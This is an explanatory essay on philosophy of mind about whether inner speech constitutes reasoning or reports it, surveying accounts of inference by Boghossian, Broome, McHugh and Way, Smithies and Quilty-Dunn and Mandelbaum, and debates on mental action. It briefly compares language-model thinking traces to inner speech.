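# Inner Speech and Reasoning: Whether Thinking in Words Is Reasoning or a Report of It

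## What are inner speech, reasoning and thinking tokens, and what is in dispute about them?

Inner speech is the silent talking to oneself that many people notice when they plan a day, rehearse a conversation or do a sum. Because it often happens while people are working something out, philosophers have long asked how it relates to reasoning. Plato held that thinking is the soul's silent conversation with itself, and Gilbert Ryle held a similar view in the mid-twentieth century. *Inner Speech* (Langland-Hassan and Vicente, 2018) recounts that most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists of the following decades disagreed. They took thinking to run in a medium of its own, and language to be mainly a means of communicating the results. A similar question now applies to language models, some of which write long passages before they answer. That text could be the reasoning itself, a help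 to it, or an account of something that happened elsewhere.

### Inner speech

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines inner speech, in terms meant to favour no side, as a mental phenomenon that is keyed to a natural language and often available to introspection. An episode is keyed to a language if it occurs in that language, or if it represents words of the language in the way an audio recording represents a speech, or both. It is available to introspection if the person has a way of knowing about it that nobody else has.

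"Natural" covers any language that people learn, including American Sign Language. It excludes any innate code the mind might think in. The best-known candidate for such a code is the language of thought, or Mentalese, which Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975. The definition also excludes talking to oneself aloud, which psychologists call private speech. It leaves open whether inner speech is literally speech, or thought, or neither.

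Inner speech is sometimes a fragment, such as "the meeting!" or "not this way", that is clear to the person but nearly useless to anyone else. At other times, as when someone prepares a lecture, it runs in whole sentences. Vicente and Martinez Manrique give these examples in *Inner Speech* (2011) and suggest that the fragmentary form may be less typical than psychologists have supposed since Lev Vygotsky, who pioneered the study of inner speech in the 1930s. In a 2009 study by Langdon and colleagues, people with schizophrenia who hear voices and healthy controls were both most likely to report thinking in full sentences.

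Inner speech can also be a monologue or a conversation, and it can carry tone, accent and pitch or hardly any sound at all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on inner speech distinguishes inner speaking, in which people seem to produce the words, from inner hearing, in which they seem to listen to them. This distinction came from studies in which people describe what they were experiencing just before a random beep. Because inner speech varies so much, a theory that fits a rehearsed lecture may well not fit a fragment such as "the meeting!". It is also uncertain how much of waking life inner speech fills. Vicente and Martinez Manrique cite one estimate of 26 per cent on average, with wide differences between people, and others of 75 per cent or more.

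### Belief, judgement and inference

Suppose someone has to say whether 27 × 14 is more than 370, and the words that go through her head are "270, and 108, so 378, yes". Ten 27s make 270, and four more make 108. This example illustrates most of the concepts needed to understand the dispute.

A person can believe that 7 × 4 is 28 without thinking about it, even while asleep. Researchers call this a standing belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes that only a few of a person's many beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once. A belief is called occurrent while it is there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute and has that belief in mind as she watches a sparrow take a dust bath.

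A judgement here is the event of settling that something is so. When the person doing the sum reaches "378", she settles a question on which she may have had no belief a few seconds earlier. She may then keep the answer as a standing belief, or forget it by lunchtime. A person's judgements may not even match her standing beliefs. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) considers people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal, yet often act and react as if they did not believe it. A phrase that lasts two seconds cannot be a state that lasts for years, so the question of whether inner words could be a person's beliefs is best put as a question about judgements.

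Reasoning is also more than a sequence of thoughts. Someone might think of 27 × 14 and then think "378" because a bus with that number goes past. The answer is right, but she hasn't inferred it. To infer a conclusion is to reach it on the basis of premises, and philosophers disagree about what this requires.

According to Munroe's *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (2023), philosophers mostly use "reasoning" for a mental process in which a person (and not merely some subsystem of her brain) forms or changes an attitude by operating on other attitudes according to rules. An attitude here is a state such as believing or supposing that something is so. In his example, which is much like the sum above, someone multiplies 15 by 6 in the head by judging that 6 × 5 is 30, that 6 × 10 is 60, and therefore that the product is 90. A reasoning episode is one stretch of such activity at a particular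 time. In the example above, it runs from the question to the "yes".

The remaining distinction is between a thought's content and its vehicle. The content is what someone thinks, and the vehicle is the state or symbol that carries it. An English sentence and a French one can both carry the content that ten 27s make 270. An abacus can also represent the number 270. On the Japanese soroban, which Munroe describes, each column has four lower beads worth one unit of that column each and an upper bead worth five. To show 270, the user pushes two lower beads to the dividing bar in the hundreds column, and the upper bead and two lower beads in the tens column. Some trained users calculate by imagining the beads, without a physical abacus. They can have the same number in mind as someone who silently says "270", but the vehicle is quite different.

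Pushing real beads is not reasoning in the dominant sense, because beads are not mental states. But Munroe argues that it can be part of how someone rationally updates a belief.

The content of inner speech is in dispute as well as its vehicle. When "dogs are mammals" goes through someone's head, the episode might represent the sound of the sentence, the fact about dogs, or both, and each answer has defenders. This matters for the sum because, if an inner "270" represents only a sound, it is hard to see how it could be a step in arithmetic without something else in the mind to interpret it.

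### Language models and thinking tokens

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. It works in tokens, which are pieces of text, often words or parts of words. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a passage of working before its final answer. The tokens in that passage are called thinking tokens, and the whole passage, read as text, is called the trace.

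Asked the question about 27 × 14, such a model might write that 27 times 10 is 270, that 27 times 4 is 108, and so on until it reaches "yes". This trace clearly resembles a person's inner speech, but it does not meet the definition of inner speech as it stands, because it is text that anyone with access can read. Whether a model has mental states or introspects at all is a further question. The definition also does not settle whether the trace is reasoning.

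### Three views of the words

The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey divides accounts of how inner speech relates to thought into three groups, which hold that inner speech expresses thoughts, that it facilitates them, or that it is itself thought, at least sometimes.

On the report view of reasoning, inner words express or report thinking done in another medium. Peter Carruthers, who once argued that some thinking takes place in natural language, now holds that judgements are always unconscious and that inner speech gives a person only indirect evidence of them.

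On the aid view, words help reasoning without being part of it. The usual example is working memory, the limited store that keeps information active for a few seconds while someone uses it. In the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model, people keep a number in that store by reciting it silently.

The constitutive view is that some inner words are themselves judgements or steps of reasoning. Christopher Gauker holds the strongest version, that all conceptual thought occurs in inner speech, though he does not use "inner speech" to mean the voice-like imagery most people have in mind. Munroe's *Thinking through talking to yourself* (2023) makes the weaker claim that an inner utterance functions as a judgement when the person experiences it with enough certainty.

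The name "report view" covers two different relations between words and thoughts, expressing and reporting. Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, contrasts "It's raining", which expresses a thought about the weather, with "I have a thought that it's raining", which reports that the speaker has that thought. If the speaker mistakenly thinks it's raining, the first sentence is false and the second is true.

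Expressing a thought ("It's raining") and reporting it ("I think it's raining") are easy to confuse because, as Rosenthal notes, they are appropriate on nearly the same occasions. In conversation, people hardly treat "I think it's raining" as a report. In an example from *The mind and its expression*, someone who asked about the weather and got that reply could not complain that they had heard only about the speaker's thoughts.

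The words "270, and 108, so 378, yes" are about numbers. If they are separate from the thinking, they express it rather than report it. A report would be something like "I did the tens first". The same distinction applies to a model's traces. If a model writes "27 times 10 is 270", the statement is true however the model arrived at its answer, but "I multiplied 27 by 10 first" is a claim about what the model did and may be false.

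The answer can differ from one episode of inner speech to another. The constitutive view concerns only *some* inner words, so it conflicts only with the claim that inner words never do more than report or assist. Within one sum, "270" might be a reminder, "so 378, yes" the judgement, and "I did the tens first" a later report. An "of course!" after a sudden solution looks more like the expression of something already settled than do the silent sentences of someone working through a hard argument.

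### What the views predict for 27 × 14

On a pure report view, the person multiplies, adds and compares the total with 370 in some other medium, perhaps Mentalese, and the words only report the results. If an experimenter suppresses her inner speech by having her repeat "the, the, the" aloud while she calculates, she should still get to "yes" about as quickly and reliably, though she may be less able to say how she got there. If she instead says "260" to herself by mistake when her thought was 270, she should still get 378.

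A defender of the aid view expects trouble in both cases. Someone working out four 27s has to hold on to the 270 in the meantime, and reciting it is a good way to do so. Without the words she will probably be slower or lose a digit, especially in longer sums. Pencil and paper should make up for much of the loss, since on this view the reasoning never consisted of the words. The slip also causes trouble, because if she picks up "260" from her recitation and adds 108, she gets 368 and her answer changes to "no".

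If the constitutive view is right about this episode, then "so 378" is the judgement, and perhaps "270" and "108" are judgements too. Without the words, those steps do not take place. She may still answer correctly, but by different reasoning, in images or in some wordless form. If "260" comes to her with conviction, she has judged that ten 27s make 260. She has no correct thought for the word to misreport, and she too ends up with 368 and "no".

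The aid view and the constitutive view therefore predict much the same behaviour here. Evidence that people do worse without the words, or make mistakes when the words are wrong, would count mainly against the pure report view. A defender of that view could still reply that repeating "the" may take up attention that the calculation needs. The defender could also reply that the person calculating may have heard "260" in her head, believed it, and carried on in Mentalese from there. But a word that she goes on to use is no longer only a report.

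Munroe has an argument that falls between the aid view and the constitutive view. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents it using the number six instead of 270. In Baddeley's model, as Munroe reads it, working memory stores only sensory representations, so "270" is stored as a sound, and the person has to interpret it as a number again before she can add 108. The word is then essential to this way of doing the sum, which is more than most people mean by an aid. But something can be essential to reasoning without being part of it, and Munroe does not conclude from this argument that the word is part of the reasoning. Keith Frankish describes people breaking a decision into smaller questions that they ask themselves in words, and he does take the importance of the words as grounds for counting them as part of the thinking.

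With a language model, the experimenter can change the words directly. She can delete "270" from a trace, or replace it with "260", and have the model continue from the altered text. If the model then answers "no", the text probably affected the answer, but that result alone does not show whether the text was a step of reasoning or something more like a note on scratch paper.

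## What makes one thought an inference from another?

If changing "270" to "260" in someone's head changes her answer, the word was one of the causes of that answer. But it may not have been a step in an inference, because one thought can cause another in many ways that don't involve inferring. Philosophers who ask what else inference requires usually work with very short examples. Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) gives one that several of them have since used.

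A man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. This takes hardly any time or effort, but he does it consciously, and he does it himself, as opposed to some subsystem of his brain. Boghossian is interested in inferences like this one and in more deliberate ones. He sets aside reasoning about what to do and automatic processing that a person is unaware of.

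### Causes that are not premises

It isn't enough that the thought about the streets comes after the other two. The person who thought "378" because a bus with that number went past also had her thoughts in the right order.

Adding that the first two thoughts must cause the third isn't enough either, as an example from Alvin Plantinga shows. Someone sees Aline, and so believes that he sees her. The belief makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other.

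Boghossian thinks a theory of inference needs more than the requirement that the premises directly cause the conclusion. He imagines a habitual depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second with nothing in between, but the man hasn't inferred the second from the first.

### The taking condition

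According to Boghossian, the depressive isn't inferring because he doesn't think that his having fun supports the claim about suffering. The idea comes from Gottlob Frege, who held that to infer is to judge something because one is aware that other truths justify it. Taken literally, Frege's wording allows only good inferences from true premises, since nobody can be aware of a justification that doesn't exist. Boghossian wants to allow for false premises and bad reasoning, so he replaces awareness with "taking". Under his taking condition, anyone who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He doesn't claim that this rules out cases like the spilt coffee. The taking still has to cause the conclusion "in the right way", and the condition doesn't specify what that way is.

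He argues that the condition explains two other things about inference. The first is the difference between deductive and inductive inference. Any inference can be judged by whether its premises guarantee the conclusion or by whether they make it more probable, so these two standards don't by themselves divide inferences into two kinds. But a mathematician would be upset to learn that her premises made her conclusion merely probable, while a scientist often would not. The difference seems to lie in how each took the premises to bear on the conclusion.

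The other is that some inferences seem impossible to make. Suppose someone claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, without knowing Andrew Wiles's proof or going through any steps of his own. Even if the theorem follows from the axioms, we feel that he couldn't have made this inference, whether or not he minded being irrational. The taking condition explains this feeling, since no ordinary person could take the axioms to support the theorem without going through a proof. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, to whom far more was obvious.

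### What taking could be

If taking is a belief, it is hard to say what the belief is about. The man in the rain example might believe that his judging the premises supports his judging the conclusion, but his reason for thinking the streets are wet is the rain, not his judgment that it rained. The belief also seems too sophisticated. In another of Boghossian's examples, a child playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. The child seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of justification. Philip Pettit's account would require a belief that one proposition follows from another, which is hardly less demanding.

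A simpler candidate is the belief that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. A child might well have a belief like that. But this candidate faces a problem that Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) made famous.

Achilles gives the Tortoise two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, (Z), is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, because he hasn't accepted (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept C, and he does. But he points out that he must accept Z only if he also accepts (D), that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. He accepts D as well. Some months later they have written down a thousand and one steps by the Tortoise's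 count, and he still hasn't drawn the conclusion.

If the conditional belief is one more premise, the thinker needs a further belief to connect the enlarged set of premises with the conclusion, and so on forever. To avoid this regress, the conditional belief would have to be a background belief instead. But a thinker bases a conclusion on its premises and not on background beliefs, and the theory was supposed to explain what basing is. Boghossian adds that the conditional belief would itself need a justification, which the thinker could probably get only by inferring. Even a justified belief would help only if the thinker could infer from it that the step was a good one.

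He then considers whether taking the premises to support the conclusion could be an intuition, like the impression that there are more whole numbers than even ones, which can persist even after someone learns that it is false. Intuitions need no justification, which removes some of these difficulties. But someone who has this intuition must still move to the conclusion, and that move again looks like an inference.

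Another proposal doesn't require a mental state of taking. It says the man inferred that the streets are wet if his beliefs about the rain caused the conclusion and he would cite them if asked for his reasons. Boghossian objects that what a person would say can be very good evidence of his reasons but can't make them his reasons, because a reason must have helped cause the conclusion at the time. The objection also applies to inner speech. Someone who silently tells herself "I think so because it rained" has reported her reason, but the report doesn't make the earlier transition an inference.

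Boghossian favours the proposal that to infer is to follow a rule. Someone who follows the rule of answering emails at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following a rule seems to involve a kind of taking. Rules would also explain why a person who can make the rain inference can make one of the same form about exotic space-times that she barely understands. But it seems that to follow the email rule, one must know what it requires, notice that an email has arrived, and infer from this that one should answer it. If all inferring is rule-following, and all rule-following involves inferring, nobody could ever begin to infer anything. Boghossian responds that rule-following can't be analysed into anything simpler. He admits that reasoning may then be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

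Wright (2012) agrees that processes below the level of the person cannot help anyone who keeps the taking condition, and concludes that we should drop it.

### Broome's rule-governed operation

John Broome also thinks that to reason is to follow a rule, and he says much more about what the rule operates on. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, he describes someone who believes that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals, and who then sees a platypus laying an egg. The two beliefs cause her to believe that platypuses are not mammals. (Platypuses are mammals, so one of her premises is false, but her reasoning is not at fault.) For this process to be conscious reasoning, she must be conscious of the contents of her beliefs and apply a rule to those contents. Here the rule might be modus ponens: from *p* and *if p then q*, derive *q*. She need not be able to state the rule, just as people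 speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. If she followed a bad rule, such as deriving *p* from *q* and *if p then q*, she would still be reasoning, though incorrectly.

This first version covers only beliefs. Now suppose someone intends to attend a conference and learns that she can't attend unless she registers in advance. If all goes well, she forms the intention to register. The proposition "I shall attend the conference" could be something she intends or merely something she believes, and it will lead her to different conclusions depending on which it is. The rule therefore has to take account of the type of attitude as well as its content. Broome writes the two as a pair, such as ⟨I shall attend the conference; intention⟩, and calls such pairs marked contents. The rules in the two examples are then:

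- from ⟨*p*; belief⟩ and ⟨if *p* then *q*; belief⟩ derive ⟨*q*; belief⟩
- from ⟨*p*; intention⟩ and ⟨if *p* then *q*; belief⟩ derive ⟨*q*; intention⟩

His full definition of conscious reasoning is "a rule-governed operation on the conscious marked contents of your attitudes".

This doesn't yet answer Boghossian's worry about how anyone can follow a rule without first inferring what it requires. *Comments on Boghossian* (Broome, 2012) proposes that you follow a rule when you act on a disposition both to do something and for it to seem right to you relative to that rule. If someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you say "125", your answer seems right. If you say "125" when asked to pick any number, it doesn't seem right in that way, and there is nothing you could check. For Broome, seeming right needn't be a feeling, but it includes being disposed to change your mind if a check came out differently.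 For example, you might say that nine sixes are 54 and then check by taking 6 from 60.

On this account, a person who reasons from beliefs to a belief implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, so she satisfies the taking condition. But Broome doesn't want to use the condition as a test, because he can't see how to extend it to intentions. He also doesn't think a reasoner must regard the premises as a good reason for anything. Someone who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement, for example, follows a rule but may think there's no reason to follow it.

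Broome calls reasoning explicit when a thinker brings contents to mind by saying sentences to herself. In the platypus case, she might state her two beliefs and then add "So platypuses are not mammals", where "so" indicates the conclusion. He does not claim that conscious reasoning has to be explicit. In his *Précis* (2016) of his book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, he says again that he does not assume this, "but there is a case for thinking it must be". If so, people can reason only with attitudes that their language can express distinctly. English is not very good at this, since "I shall go to Venice" can express either an intention or a belief.

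A draft of the book seems to have gone further. The passage Boghossian quotes from it describes reasoning as a process in which you say to yourself the contents of the attitudes you start from, and he objects that this is too restrictive. *Broome on Reasoning* (McHugh and Way 2015) quotes the finished book's definition, which requires the attitudes to be conscious but does not mention saying anything. Broome holds that even in explicit reasoning, the thinker does not operate on the words: "You operate on meanings, not on representations."

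### Reasoning with an aim

Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way accept that reasoning is probably a kind of rule-following, but they don't think that following a rule for moving between attitudes is enough. Someone terrified of spiders might adopt the rule of dropping any attitude to the proposition that there is a spider around. She could follow it successfully, but it would be odd to call that reasoning. Broome discusses a rule for moving from believing that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, to believing that you hear trumpets. He insists that anyone who derives the conclusion by following this rule is reasoning. McHugh and Way, in *What is Reasoning?*, reply that a person could follow it while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. The move might even seem right to her in Broome's sense, because it conforms to the rule. Broome can't avoid the problem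 by appealing to the word "derive", because if deriving a conclusion just means reasoning to it, the definition is circular.

They think the trumpet rule lacks an aim. House-building has the aim of providing shelter, and an activity without that aim wouldn't be house-building, even if it involved laying bricks. Reasoning has the aim of getting fitting attitudes, which are true beliefs and intentions to do things worth choosing. Unlike chess, which someone can play without trying to win, reasoning requires trying to get things right. Someone who reasons badly still has this aim but fails to achieve it.

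They find evidence for this in how people apply their rules. We usually believe what others tell us, but not when we know the speaker is a liar. Someone who believes *p* and *if p then q*, but finds *q* incredible, will often give up one of the premises instead of accepting *q*. If a person realises that a pattern of reasoning leads from truths to falsehoods, she stops using it. If she carried on, it would be hard to see her as still reasoning.

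The aim also explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the axioms. According to McHugh and Way, people who aim at true beliefs are willing to follow a rule only if they are in some way sensitive to its leading from truths to truths. Ordinary people lack this sensitivity for so large a step. This removes some of the support for the taking condition, because the lack of sensitivity explains why they can't make the inference without appeal to a separate state of taking.

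It's less clear how an aim can guide each step without the thinker first inferring which step would serve it. McHugh and Way answer that we follow particular rules as a way of following a more general rule, which is to get fitting attitudes and not unfitting ones, and that our dispositions show this. They grant that they haven't fully described these dispositions, but anyone who says that reasoning involves rules needs some account of this kind, so the gap isn't a problem for their view in particular.

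### Inference without taking

In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Declan Smithies goes further than Broome and denies that inference involves taking at all. Smithies starts from cases of knowledge. You go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that he will. You must have worked it out from what you know about him and the forecast, but you had no conscious thought that one thing supported another. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know who is there but probably has no concept of support.

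Smithies discusses Boghossian's answers to both cases. In later work, Boghossian suggests that children acquire a general concept of support, the one we express with "so", at around three or four. He would then have to deny that the toddler infers. His answer to the waking case is that the belief could be a new intuition that background beliefs caused but did not justify. Smithies objects, convincingly, that if your beliefs about your friend had been lucky guesses, you would not *know* on waking that he will cancel. The new belief therefore depends on the old ones to count as knowledge, not only to exist.

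The toddler is a weaker example because a learned link between the sound and her father would also produce "Dada!" To tell whether she made an inference, we'd need to know how she would respond if she learned that somebody else had a key.

Smithies points out that the depressive presumably already believed that the world is full of suffering, and that the thought of having fun merely reminded him of it. If we stipulate that the belief is new, it is no longer obvious that he hasn't made a very irrational inference. John Turri gives a clearer example of one belief directly causing another without inference, in which a neural malfunction makes a man's belief that the lettuce has wilted cause his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. But adding a state of taking doesn't help with such cases. Suppose the depressive does take his having fun to support the claim that the world is full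 of suffering, and that this causes him, by mere association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain, and if the same association had led him to believe that the world is full of suffering, he wouldn't have inferred that either.

A defender of the taking condition can reply that it requires the man to draw his conclusion *because of* the support he saw, and he didn't. That seems right, but it relies on an unexplained notion of drawing a conclusion. Smithies answers that if Boghossian may use that notion without explaining it, so may everyone else, and then the taking isn't needed to explain inference. He offers no analysis of his own and doubts that anyone will find one.

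It is still very odd to think "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, compares such cases with Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it." He thinks a theory of inference should be required to explain these cases instead of satisfying the taking condition. Smithies agrees that this combination of thoughts is irrational, and that reflective adults usually have at least a dispositional belief that their premises support their conclusions. But he thinks people sometimes have that belief because they are disposed to make the inference, not the other way round. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, looks for a middle way, an unreflective notion of taking that could apply to both people and other animals.

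### Rules built into the mind

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who approach the subject from cognitive science, ask what distinguishes an inference from an association when both are fast and unconscious. Someone absorbed in a book doesn't consciously notice the door opening, but a moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. This could be an association. But if the person who opens the door is usually her landlord, and she knows that he is abroad, she seems to have used that information to form her belief. The same kind of evidence would help with the toddler's case.

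According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions*, the basic kind of inference is a "bare inferential transition." It takes a thinker from one mental representation to another, and both must have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. (A photograph lacks such parts, since there is no one right way to divide it.) The transition must happen solely because a rule built into the mind's architecture links representations with the first structure to representations with the second. Roughly, a rule is built in if the system makes the transition whenever nothing interferes. Neither the thinker nor the system has to represent the rule. This stops Carroll's regress at the first step, because the Tortoise would need only a mind that works by modus ponens, not a further premise that he could refuse.

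Unlike inferences, associations don't depend on the structure of the thoughts involved and can't be argued away. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But if she associates thoughts of Donald Trump's presidency with thoughts of the sun exploding, good arguments that the two are unrelated won't break the link. She has to encounter one repeatedly without the other. Experimenters can therefore test whether a link is an inference or an association by seeing which of these methods breaks it.

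Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that such transitions occur without awareness. Participants saw a premise of the form "if *p* then *q*" for 2.5 seconds. Then *p* appeared between masking images for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice consciously, and this made *q* easier to process. When *q* was the hidden premise, it did not make *p* easier to process. A mere association should work in both directions, so the result is good evidence of sensitivity to logical form. But it doesn't show that participants came to believe *q*, only that they processed it more easily. They also read the conditional consciously, so only part of the inference took place outside awareness.

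The account has the awkward consequence that some apparent short inferences may be associations. Going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" seems like an inference, but the structure of the first sentence doesn't guarantee the second. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say it is an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that if something is red, it is coloured. Otherwise it is an association, which experimenters should in principle be able to break by the usual methods.

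Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account also doesn't fit easily with McHugh and Way's point that people sometimes reject a premise when they see where it leads, because a rule in the architecture operates regardless of what someone believes about the conclusion. The best reply is probably that the rule only brings *q* to mind, and whether the person then believes it or reconsiders her premises is a separate question. But then a bare inferential transition is only a small part of what we usually call reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves say that conscious reasoning involves much more than they explain.

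Boghossian had considered a similar picture and thought it might well describe automatic thinking. He thought it left out reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. To account at least partly for such reasoning, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a rich inferential transition as one that the thinker is disposed to endorse, by having a thought of the form "*p*, therefore *q*". They imagine a logician who holds a theory on which modus ponens is invalid. Her mind still moves from the premises to the conclusion as everyone else's does, but she wouldn't endorse the step. The definition captures a real difference between people. However, a disposition to endorse a step need not have helped to produce it, and Boghossian wanted the thinker to draw the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it.

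### Sentences in the right order

An actor learning his lines says to himself, "It rained last night. If it rained last night, the streets are wet. So the streets are wet." He has gone through an argument without inferring anything. This sounds strange because "inference" has two senses, which Boghossian (2019) separates in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*. The word can mean an argument, which is a set of propositions, one of them the conclusion, but Boghossian uses it for a psychological transition, such as moving from one belief to another. In his sense, Achilles could fill his notebook with arguments without the Tortoise inferring Z.

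All the accounts agree that the actor isn't inferring, but for different reasons. He doesn't take the lines about rain to support the line about the streets, or draw any conclusion because of them. He forms no new belief by operating on the contents of old ones, as Broome requires, and he lacks the aim McHugh and Way require because he isn't trying to find out about the streets. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, he isn't inferring because the third sentence came from memory rather than from its structural relation to the first two. Even a person who sincerely believes all three sentences might say them in that order out of habit. The word "so" often expresses that a speaker takes one thing to support another, but it doesn't settle whether the speaker is inferring, since the actor says it too.

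The words a person says to herself sometimes don't show which reasoning she is doing, or whether she is reasoning at all. Two people might each say to themselves "I shall attend the conference", add that they won't be there unless they register first, and end with "So I shall register in advance." One of them intends to attend and is deciding to register. The other merely expects to attend, because she always ends up going, and is predicting that she'll register. In Broome's terms, their marked contents differ, but English expresses both in the same words.

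None of these authors says outright that reasoning requires sentences of a natural language. Boghossian rejects the idea. But if inferring requires a concept of support, and children acquire that concept along with the word "so", they may still need language to learn to infer. McHugh and Way write their examples in words for convenience and do not assume that reasoning requires inner or outer speech. Smithies is willing to credit dogs with inference. Broome comes closest to saying that reasoning requires language. He remarks, without arguing for it, that there is a case for thinking that reasoning must be explicit.

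Reasoning can happen without inner sentences, but they may still contribute to it when they occur. Boghossian and Broome hold that reasoning operates on contents and not on symbols, so an inner sentence can at most bring to mind the content that the thinker reasons with. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, an inference depends on the structure of its vehicles, the representations that carry the thoughts. They have in mind representations of the kind that Fodor called Mentalese. But English sentences have that sort of structure too, and their definition of inference doesn't exclude silently spoken sentences from the representations that the rule applies to.

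## Is reasoning something a thinker does, and how does the act relate in time to the words?

Boghossian, Broome, and McHugh and Way all describe reasoning as something people do. But the answer to a hard problem often just comes to the person working on it, and then it isn't obvious that they did anything in reaching it.

Frankfort (2022), in *Action and Reaction*, gives an example of deliberation in which someone silently tells herself that she had better take an umbrella if it's likely to rain. She asks, "Does it look like rain?", answers that it might, and ends with "I will take my umbrella." At some point in these few seconds, she judges that it might rain and decides to take her umbrella. Philosophers disagree about whether judging and deciding are things she does or things that happen to her, and whether they take as long as the sentences do.

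### Setting the mind going

Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argues that very little of what goes on in a mind is action. On his view, the person with the umbrella can turn her mind to the weather, concentrate, and keep her attention there. She then has to wait for the judgement that it might rain, which, if all goes well, arrives through what he calls the "natural causality of reason". Such processes are ballistic because, once started, they run largely by themselves, as a ball does after it leaves the hand. If her silent question helps to direct her attention, then asking it may be part of what she does, but the answer and the decision are not.

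In *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Seli (2017) finds two arguments for that view. The first is that deliberating feels to Strawson like waiting for something to come to mind. The second is that nobody has intentional control over what comes. Frankfort quotes part of the reasoning for the second. If a person had intended in advance to think precisely that it might rain, that thought would already have been in her mind for her to adopt, and if it wasn't there, she can't have chosen it.

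This argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that people don't select their thoughts in advance by their content. Selecting them that way would be a problem, because someone who could simply choose to judge that it will stay dry would no longer be finding out about the weather. Many ordinary acts, such as looking in a drawer to see what is there, also have outcomes that people can't choose. Seli objects that Strawson demands direct control, which rules out anything a person achieves by doing something else. Seli argues that even the few mental events Strawson accepts as actions would fail that standard.

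Seli also doubts the argument from experience, because Strawson's beliefs about agency may have affected how deliberating feels to him. In a 2014 experiment by Lynn and colleagues, participants underestimated the time between a voluntary action and its effect less after reading essays against free will than after reading neutral ones. Researchers treat this underestimate as a sign of feeling in control. The task involved bodily movements, so the result is only indirect evidence about thinking. Still, it gives some reason not to rely on one philosopher's report of what deliberation is like, or on the reports of people who feel fully in charge of their thoughts.

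Alfred Mele also holds that thoughts often just happen, but he counts more of what surrounds them as action. In his example, which Frankfort retells, Gail tries to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Her thinking of "goat" is not an action, because the word just comes to her. The same is true of the other six, so her thinking of seven animals isn't an action either. But her *trying to bring it about* that she thinks of seven is an action, and if she succeeds, her bringing it about is also an action.

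Gail can do things to help. Frankfort imagines that she gets stuck after several mammals, turns her mind to fish, and comes up with "goldfish", "guppy" and "grouper". In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of Mele's distinction, trying to bring it about that one x-es is different from what one does in order to bring it about. Gail is trying to bring it about that she thinks of seven animals, and turning to fish is what she does in order to bring that about.

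In the umbrella case, the person asks about the rain to try to get herself to decide. "It might rain" then corresponds to "goat" in Mele's example. The decision fits the example less clearly, because deciding isn't retrieving something from memory. Mele's account, like Strawson's, treats the arrival of a thought as something that happens. But it credits her with bringing about the result, much as someone can get herself to sleep by counting sheep even though falling asleep is not something she does.

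### Whether inner speech is an action

Strawson and Mele discuss thoughts in general, while Gregory (2020), in *Are Inner Speech Utterances Actions?*, asks whether the silent words are actions. He accepts that someone who consciously decides to say "Grass is green" to herself, and then does so, has acted. His claim is about the ordinary monologue that accompanies a person's day. For example, someone walking through a park in late winter notices green leaves, and the words "Spring's starting" go through her head. Gregory tests such utterances against three well-known theories of action.

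According to Donald Davidson, an action is something we can explain by the agent's reasons, which consist of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If the walker wonders why she said "Spring's starting", she could answer that she wanted to make this fact salient to herself and believed that saying it would do so. Gregory thinks she would be making this up, and that the honest answer is "I don't know. I just did." He argues that people sometimes misspeak aloud because they wrongly believe a sentence will express what they mean. If they had such beliefs about their inner utterances, some of those would be false too, and they would sometimes misspeak silently, which Gregory says they never seem to do.

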